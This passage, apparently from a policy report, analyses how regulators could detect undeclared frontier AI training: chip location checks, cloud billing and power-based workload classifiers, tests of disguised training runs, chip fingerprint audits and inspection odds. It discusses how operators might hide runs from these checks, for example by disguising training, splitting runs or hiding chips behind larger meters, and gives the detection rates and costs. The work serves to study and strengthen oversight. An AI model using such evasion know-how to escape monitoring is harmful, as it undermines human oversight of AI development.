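| Know how many chips it has | Chip sellers and owners | Sales and inventory records in use; remote location checks proposed |
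| Tell training from other work | Provider, or an inspector with a power meter | Tested on single chips and servers, and in simulations |
| Estimate the compute used | Provider | Chip-hours in use for billing; estimates from power tested |
| Check the developer's declaration | Developer, provider and the chips' own logs | Proposed, with some parts tested |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into two tasks, checking the uses that operators declare and ruling out undeclared ones. Undeclared work could take place at a known data center or a hidden one. Extra sites add some work to the first task but make the second much harder.

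### Counting chips and checking where they are

A regulator can compare the number of chips sellers say they shipped with the number owners say they hold, but the comparison becomes unreliable once someone resells or smuggles chips. A location check would help. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the round-trip time. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* how measurements from several servers narrow down the position. The method can often establish which country a chip is in, but not which building it is in or what it is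 computing.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rated this kind of tracking as highly feasible within two to four years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that chipmakers could add it without new chips by updating the firmware, the basic software stored on a chip.

No US law requires location checks yet. The Chip Security Act, which passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026, would require them or something similar for exported AI chips. It is one of three chip-security bills that might become part of the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). That bill's final text was due in December.

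The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia's private view is better evidence than the association's because the company would have to do much of the work, although Foster has nothing in writing.

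The committee's version of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism and lets it choose which kind. One option is "periodic" audits at the buyer's site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that periodic audits need not be random, and that an owner who knows the date can move the chips beforehand. The objection is sound, though she claims no legal expertise.

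The bill covers only exported chips, so it would not affect most of the largest known sites, which are in the United States. It would improve oversight most at foreign sites with unknown owners, such as DayOne Nusajaya.

### What a provider can learn from its own records

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines how much a cloud provider could find out without reading its customers' code or data. It distinguishes workload classification, which identifies the kind of work a customer is doing, from compute accounting, which estimates how much computing that work uses.

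Billing records are the simplest evidence of whether a customer is training a model. They list the type and number of chips and the hours of use, and are hard for the customer to falsify. Someone who rents tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network for two months is probably training a model. Power records also help distinguish training from inference. Training keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), whereas the load from inference varies with users' requests. Network traffic is also evidence, because chips in a training run exchange data with one another in regular patterns and communicate little with the internet, while chips that serve users constantly receive questions and send answers.

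Compute providers already collect most of the data needed to identify training runs, because they use it to bill customers and keep their machines working. To use it for oversight, a provider would first list the chip configurations large enough to train a frontier model. It would then record data from known workloads on each configuration and use these examples to set rules or train a classifier to identify what a customer is running. Customers who rent such a configuration would declare their workload, and the provider would compare the declaration with the result from the rules or classifier and follow up doubtful cases.

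Heim and colleagues cite earlier classifiers that were 95% accurate across ten types of AI model, but warn that a 5% error rate may be too high if mistakes lead to false reports to a regulator. Researchers ran most of the test workloads themselves, so the workloads were probably more uniform than real customers' work.

Compute accounting starts from the same billing records. The table applies it to Cedar, the invented firm that rented 4,000 H100s from Alder for 90 days. The idle time and the share of compute used for training are assumptions.

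| Evidence | Alder's estimate | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and hours billed | Most that Cedar could have done in 16-bit arithmetic | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| Usual utilisation of 40% | Likely total if the chips were never idle | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Power records with 20% idle time | Likely total | 9.9 × 10^24 |
| Classifier result of three-quarters training | Likely training compute | 7.4 × 10^24 |

The last figure is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. But if Cedar's utilisation was 55% instead of 40%, its training compute was about 1.02 × 10^25, just over the threshold. If Cedar used 8-bit arithmetic, the figures could double. Alder's records are therefore enough to justify a closer look at Cedar, but not to determine which side of the threshold it is on, which Cedar's training logs could show.

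Heim and colleagues recommend that providers estimate the rate of computing as well as the total. A high rate can reveal a customer who moves a run from one provider to another to keep each total below the threshold. If the customer uses both providers at once, the amount of data its machines exchange with outside addresses may reveal the run. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* notes that such detection would be difficult unless the providers share information.

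### Tests of 2026

Four papers from 2026 test whether an observer can detect training when the operator tries to hide it. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used once-per-second readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. They ran 162 kinds of work on nine GPU models. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead measured the current with a probe clamped around the power cables of one Nvidia H200.

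In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a single meter measuring the total power of a data center. They looked for the rhythm of a training run, in which chips alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a probe on one H200 to record both permitted work and hidden training. He built his detector only from the recordings of permitted work, and it raised an alarm at anything that differed from them.

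| Test | Setting | Main result | Hardest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | One to eight GPUs | 98.2% accuracy | 43% to 87% of disguised training identified |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One GPU | 97% accuracy | 48% to 88% identified, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data center | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms | 87% of disguised runs detected within a day |
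| Kimpson | One GPU | All 188 hidden episodes detected | Fails if the recordings of permitted work are corrupt |

Disguising a run usually took substantially more compute. The methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. The most effective one against the simulated meter required 93% more compute to reach the same result, though they measured this only on a very small model. A developer who has to double the size of a large run to hide it also needs more chips, which makes the run easier to notice in other ways.

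These results are encouraging, but even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the customers it flags. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mistook other work for training about 3% of the time. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large customers, ten of whom are secretly training models. If the error rate were the same for customers, the provider would probably flag all ten, along with about 30 who had done nothing wrong. That many false flags would be acceptable if the provider then questioned the flagged customers, but not if it cut off their service.

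How far a reading can be trusted also depends on who controls the measuring equipment. A tenant can't alter the readings that a cloud company takes from its own chips, so Rahman and Tajdari's method suits a provider checking its customers. But a regulator checking the provider would need readings that the provider can't forge. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, point out that the tamper-resistant equipment this requires does not exist yet. An inspector's own probe avoids the problem but requires physical access to the server.

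A facility meter is easier to install and protect, and two readings a second are enough to detect the repeating pattern of work in a training run. But a permitted run produces the same pattern, so the meter can't easily show whether a site that has declared one run is also running a second.

Power draw is a poor guide to how much computing a chip does. The energy an operation takes depends on the number format, the data and the chip's settings, all of which the operator controls. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues measured this variation on Nvidia A100 chips and calculated how much hidden work even a perfect power meter could miss. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared number format, because hidden work could use a faster format. A workload they ran hid at least 0.41 times that capacity. When the verifier could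 re-run the declared work under known conditions, the worst case fell to 0.059 times that capacity.

If those fractions also held for 32,500 H100s over 90 days, the three limits would be about 2.9 × 10^26, 1.0 × 10^26 and 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Even under the lowest limit, a hidden run could exceed the EU's threshold. Billing records of chip-hours give a better limit than power use does, if the regulator trusts the provider.

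All these methods also work only if training continues to look different from inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the difference may fade as developers use more compute to run models and adapt them after training.

### When tenants share a site

In the simulated data center, one job took 90% of the AI computing power and eight smaller ones shared the rest. A multi-tenant facility may have no dominant job, and a meter at the entrance would record all tenants' combined electricity use. The operator knows which machines it has assigned to each tenant, so it can meter them separately. An outside inspector would need the list of assignments as well as the meter.

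Developers can split a training run across short rentals, because providers rent chips for periods from seconds to months and a run can be paused and resumed later. A customer may therefore use a large amount of compute over a year without ever looking like a large customer. To detect this, the provider has to add up chip-hours over long periods and across all of a customer's accounts.

Encryption only partly limits what a cloud provider can see. The H100 and many other chips have a trusted execution environment, a protected area where customers can process data and run models without the provider being able to read the data, the model or the code. The provider can still see how many chips the customer rented, how much power they drew and how much data they exchanged, so it can roughly classify the workload and account for the compute used. The same technology might let a customer prove that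 it ran a particular safety test without revealing anything else, but nobody had fully validated this in commercial use when Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024.

Providers generally promise not to look at customers' data unless maintenance or a legal order requires it. Detailed measurements can undermine that promise. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks in which researchers used physical signals to recover a model's design and weights, so a fast probe on a shared server could expose the secrets of tenants who aren't under suspicion. A slow facility meter should reveal much less, which is a good reason to begin with the meter and use probes only after an alarm.

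### Checking a declaration after the run

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a scheme for checking declarations even after training has finished. Governments would track who owns each AI chip. At random moments, a chip's firmware would store a digital fingerprint of the part of the model in the chip's memory. Developers would keep a transcript of each run, including the data, the settings and saved copies of the model.

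Inspectors would then choose chips at random, check them for tampering and read their fingerprints. For each fingerprint, the developer would have to supply the transcript of the run that produced it. The inspectors would check each transcript by repeating short stretches of training, on equipment that protects the developer's secrets. A fingerprint without a matching transcript would be evidence of an undeclared run.

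The table shows how many chips inspectors would need to check each year for a 90% chance of catching a training run within 30 days of its end. Shavit assumes that each chip stores a fingerprint every ten days on average.

| Training compute | Owner with 100,000 H100s | World stock of 10 million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
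| 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

The number of chips inspectors need to sample depends on what share of the chips took part in the run, not on how many sites they are spread across. If an owner spreads the same chips over ten sites instead of one, inspectors have to travel more, but they don't have to check more chips. They could also have the selected chips sent to a neutral location, which would suit owners who don't want inspectors inside their data centers. The number of owners matters more than the number of sites, because if several owners each contribute a few chips to one run, an audit of any single owner is less likely to find it. Shavit proposes that an international body sample all owners' chips as if they belonged to one owner.

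Such a body could have fewer inspectors than the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had 280 in 2021. Shavit calculated that catching training runs of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world would take about 232 inspectors, if each checked 1,000 chips a year. He assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. That equals 30 million H100e, close to the world total of about 32 million that Epoch AI's September figures imply.

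Shavit's proposal shows what reliable chip records would make possible, but no regulator could introduce it today. It needs firmware that owners can't replace, and Scher and Thiergart judge that the H100's protection against reinstalling older firmware is probably not secure enough. Shavit also acknowledges that nobody has a proven way to detect a forged transcript.

Baker and colleagues develop these ideas for agreements between rival states. They describe six sources of evidence:

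- security features on the chips
- devices that tap the traffic between chips
- outside sensors such as power meters
- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

States could use the last three with little preparation, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The first three need considerably more research to keep a determined state from getting around them, though operators could add some versions of the traffic taps and sensors to existing chips.

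Under the sensor approach, inspectors would re-run samples of the declared work on a small cluster both sides trust. They would then check whether all the declared work adds up to the total estimated from the sensor readings. The later results on power suggest that the second check is the weaker one, at least if the sensors measure only power.

### The effect of more sites on inspections

Until chips keep trustworthy logs, inspectors have to choose which sites to visit. Suppose one of N sites hosts an undeclared run. If inspectors visit five sites at random and always recognise the run when they reach it, they find it with probability 5/N. Over four independent rounds, the probability of finding it at least once is 1 − (1 − 5/N)^4.

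| Sites | One round | Four rounds | Visits per round for 95% over four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 94% | 6 |
| 35 | 14% | 46% | 19 |
| 100 | 5% | 19% | 53 |
| 200 | 2.5% | 10% | 106 |

The 35-site row matches the number of known sites with at least 100,000 H100e, and the 200-site row matches the earlier illustration of how many frontier-scale sites might exist in total. The number of visits must grow in proportion to the number of sites to keep the same chance of success.

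The four-round figures assume that the run is still going in every round or has left evidence behind. If inspectors come once a quarter, a 90-day run coincides with only about one round, so with 100 sites the chance of detecting it is 5% rather than 19%. Fingerprints stored on the chips would raise the chance back to 19% because inspectors could discover the run afterwards. If inspectors who visit the right site recognise the run only half the time, the one-round figures halve.

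Dividing a run among several listed sites makes it easier to find. If a run is split across five of 100 sites, inspectors who visit five sites at random have a 23% chance of reaching at least one that hosts part of it. Splitting therefore helps a developer hide a run only if the pieces are harder to recognise or some of the sites are not on the list.

Whether a given chance of detection deters cheating depends on the gain and the penalty. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, uses a rule from the theory of arms control inspections, under which a rational actor cheats only if the probability of getting caught is below gain ÷ (gain + penalty). With a 94% chance of detection, a penalty worth a fifteenth of the gain is enough to deter. With a 19% chance, the penalty has to be more than four times the gain. If a developer expects to earn billions from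 a model, fines more than four times that gain would be hard to impose.

### Choosing which sites to visit

Inspectors can do much better by narrowing the list first. Suppose 40 of the 100 sites are large enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days. Meters detect a pattern typical of training at 25 of these, and 15 of the 25 have declared runs that seem to explain it, which leaves a shortlist of ten sites.

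The screening may wrongly exclude the site that hosts the run, for instance because a declared run is also under way there. If the site stays on a shortlist of M sites with probability s, five visits find the run with probability s × 5/M. The table assumes that if the screening misses a site once, it misses that site in every round.

| How inspectors choose five sites | One round | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|
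| At random from all 100 | 5% | 19% |
| From the 40 large enough | 12.5% | 41% |
| From a shortlist of ten that is right 90% of the time | 45% | 84% |
| From a shortlist of ten that is right half the time | 25% | 47% |
| Four from the 90% shortlist and one from the other 90 sites | 36% | 79% |

A shortlist that is wrong half the time still easily beats random visits, and it would do worse in a single round only if it were wrong more than 90% of the time. The approach in the last row is slightly less accurate but leaves no site completely safe from inspection, which is worthwhile because operators will learn what inspectors look for.

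Each method uses 20 visits over four rounds, but the shortlist also requires the regulator to have capacity figures for all 100 sites, and meters and declarations at 40 of them. Someone also has to respond to alarms. Kimpson and colleagues set their daily test to raise a false alarm about 0.1% of the time. At 40 sites, that would mean about 15 false alarms a year, which would use up most of the 20 visits if inspectors had to investigate each one in person.

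Cluster size is the easiest criterion to apply, but it rules out few sites unless the compute threshold is high. Almost every site on a list of large clusters could host a run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold. A regulator monitoring for runs above that threshold would have to rely on power use and declarations, and would have many more sites to consider.

### Runs at small hidden sites

Parshall considers a training run split across unlisted sites in groups of 16 H100s, the largest cluster that a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would leave unregistered. With cooling, each group draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households, so it would stand out in a home. It would also stand out on its own business meter, because it draws almost the same power day and night. Only 0.8% of the larger buildings in one measured sample had such a steady load.

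An operator could still hide a group behind the meter of a larger business. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 US sites use at least five times as much electricity as one group, enough to mask it. The table shows how many groups a two-year run would need and how many random inspections a year would give a 95% chance of finding at least one group within those two years. The worst case assumes that operators can hide groups inside much larger businesses.

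| Training compute | Groups of 16 chips | Inspections a year | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,100 | 40,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,650 | 6,750 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 270 | 800 |

For comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. Catching training runs of 10^26 FLOP would take far fewer inspections, but catching runs at the EU's threshold would take about as many or more. Larger runs take fewer inspections to catch because they would have to be spread across more hidden sites, and finding any one site exposes the run.

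These estimates assume that inspectors always find the chips when they visit, that utilities share their meter data, and that nobody generates power off the grid. Some utilities already do similar work. BC Hydro in Canada compared the electricity entering parts of its network with what its customers' meters recorded, and reduced cannabis growers' electricity theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that each growing site used about as much power as a group of 16 chips.

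### Which authority can inspect a site

A government can normally send inspectors to a site abroad only if the host government agrees. It can demand records from its own companies about their activities abroad, although the host country may object. Nscale's site in Portugal involves three governments, because the chips belong to Nscale, a British company, and the tenant is Microsoft, an American one.

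| Authority | Whom it can reach | What it could obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal | Anyone operating at the site | Access to the building, chips and power supply |
| United Kingdom | Nscale | Chip inventory and customer records |
| United States | Microsoft, and the sellers of American chips | Records of who uses the chips, and conditions on future exports |
| European Commission | Any developer with a model on the EU market | Compute estimate, documents and access to the model |

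These are the most direct routes available, but a government would need a law that lets it use them. None of the rules with compute thresholds provides for visits to data centers. An inspector from Portugal could count the chips but might find that only Microsoft knows who is using them. The Commission could ask the developer, but only if it already knew the model existed. To check one run, Portugal, Microsoft, the Commission and the developer would have to exchange information they currently have no duty to share.

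There is little research on this problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) surveys ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements but leaves aside legal and sovereignty questions. Arms control offers a precedent. Shavit notes that Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles under the START treaties because it received the same assurance in return. Such a bargain is easier to reach between two governments than among the dozens that may eventually host large clusters, and the companies that own the chips would also have to cooperate.

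Countries that refuse inspections weaken monitoring by more than their share of sites. Suppose 20 of the 100 sites are in such countries. A developer hiding a training run would choose one of those 20, so inspecting the other 80 would not find it. Other governments would have to rely on satellite images, intelligence, and any records they can demand from the chips' sellers, owners and tenants.
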